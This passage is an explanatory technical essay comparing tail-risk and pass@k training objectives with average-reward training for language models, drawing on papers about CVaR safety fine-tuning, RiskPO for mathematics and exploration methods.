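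*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the tail separately for each prompt. The model takes the risk level as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it is without retraining it. A second network predicts the threshold y in the shortfall formula for CVaR. The risk level stays fixed for the whole answer, which avoids the errors that arise when a planner tracks a changing level. On a test of harmful answers, the model scored 8.54 at a risk level it hadn't trained on, compared with 8.58 for a model trained separately for that level.

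Their comparisons also show that caution has a downside. The table compares two models trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method. One was trained on the worst 10% of answers and the other on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary training. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Measured on | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
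| Film reviews | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Harmful answers | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| Harmful answers | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Toxic continuations | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 |
| Toxic continuations | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 |

Near-average performance fell only on the film reviews, and the drop of 0.10 is smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.25 across the five runs. So tail training need not reduce average performance much. But these results come from a model with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and automatic classifiers produced the scores.

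A level of 10% is also far from rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that even very unlikely answers will occur when people query a model billions of times a day. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a batch of 500 has only a 5% chance of containing one, so the worst answers picked from each batch will seldom include a harmful one. To measure the risk, the paper proposes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. Training against such answers would probably need something similar.

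*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of harm instead of one tail average. For every level of harm, the trained model must be no more likely than a reference model to exceed that level.

As with late deliveries, an ordinary average is enough when only the frequency of harm matters. Chaudhary and colleagues object to limits on average harm because very good answers can offset very bad ones. Such offsetting is possible with a graded score, but not if every harmful answer scores −1 and every other answer scores 0. CVaR is useful when some harmful answers are much worse than others and the designer can't say in advance how much worse each should count.

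### Hard questions as the tail

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a tail objective in *RiskPO* to make a model better at mathematics. Their tail is the questions the model gets wrong. The worst answers to a single hard question are all simply wrong, so they group questions into bundles of five and score each bundle from 0 to 5. Bundles in the worst fifth get extra weight, and those in the best fifth get no weight.

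Suppose the cut-off scores for the worst and best fifths are 1 and 4, and the tail counts double. Bundles with scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 then get advantages of −5, −3, −2, −1, 0 and 0. All five answers in a bundle share its advantage, so a right answer gets −3 if the other four are wrong.

On six mathematics tests, a 1.5B model trained with RiskPO averaged 46.7% with one try. GRPO reached 40.4%, and DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, reached 43.9%. RiskPO's lead over DAPO is less reliable than it looks, because 60% of it comes from three questions. These are from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition with 30 questions a year. RiskPO's scores there correspond to ten right answers in each year, and DAPO's to eight and nine.

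Bundling seems to matter as much as the tail weighting. On two easier tests, RiskPO averaged 68.3% with bundles of five but only 65.8% without bundles, below GRPO's 66.6%. Bundles of ten did little better than GRPO, probably because each answer then shares its credit with nine others.

During training, the average reward was almost the same under RiskPO and GRPO, but the average over the worst bundles was clearly higher under RiskPO, so the better bundles must have done slightly worse than under GRPO. On new questions, RiskPO's overall average was higher too. Raising that average was the reason for using the tail objective.

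### Would better exploration do as well?

One could accept all these results and still argue that average success is the right objective. A model that solves every prompt on every attempt maximizes both average success and pass@k. On this view, the new objectives help mainly because they keep the model trying different answers, and a better exploration method could do that directly.

The usual way to encourage exploration is an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for spreading probability over many possible tokens. Walder and Karkhanis tried several bonus strengths and reported the best. With it, Gemma2 9B solved 4.0% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with one try and 8.9% with 16, far below pass@k training. On coding, it solved 65.3% with 16 tries, compared with 61.0% for ordinary training and 71.9% for pass@k training. Chen and colleagues found that the strongest of three bonuses made training collapse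 and that the other two did worse than pass@k training. They also rewarded 10% to 50% of wrong answers at random, which made the model worse, so the gains from pass@k don't come merely from rewarding some wrong answers.

But an entropy bonus is a crude tool, and the comparison with DAPO is more favourable to the average-reward approach. DAPO keeps that approach, and one of its changes lets training raise the probability of unlikely tokens faster. In Ren and colleagues' results, DAPO's improvement over GRPO was more than half as large as RiskPO's. Chen and colleagues used the same change in their ordinary training, and switching to pass@k still raised the 7B model's single-try score by five points, but did not raise the 32B model's.

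Newer methods go further in this direction. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps average success as the objective and changes the limits on each update so that rare correct answers keep their influence. *EXPO* (2026) adjusts the penalty for drifting away from the starting model and draws more prompts from the edge of what the model can solve. The pass@k and RiskPO experiments didn't include either method as a baseline, so they can't show that a new objective beats the best available exploration methods.

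Too much training may also be part of the problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) considers prompts that the model already solves one time in eight. With 256 tries, the model almost never fails on them, so more training on those prompts can't raise pass@256, but it can lower it if the model loses its few right answers to other prompts. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, examines those other prompts. A model that solves a prompt 1% of the time will write no right answer in 92% of groups of eight, so its ability can disappear before training reinforces it. Zhou concludes that developers should also decide which prompts are safe to train on. Limiting training and selecting prompts can both leave average success as the objective.

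Exploration can't replace the pass@k objective when the user will draw several answers and the model can't master every prompt. The even model, which solves each prompt half the time, and the specialist, which always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, both average 0.5. Ordinary training therefore doesn't favour either, however well it explores. But if the user can check four answers, the even model succeeds 94% of the time and the specialist 50%.
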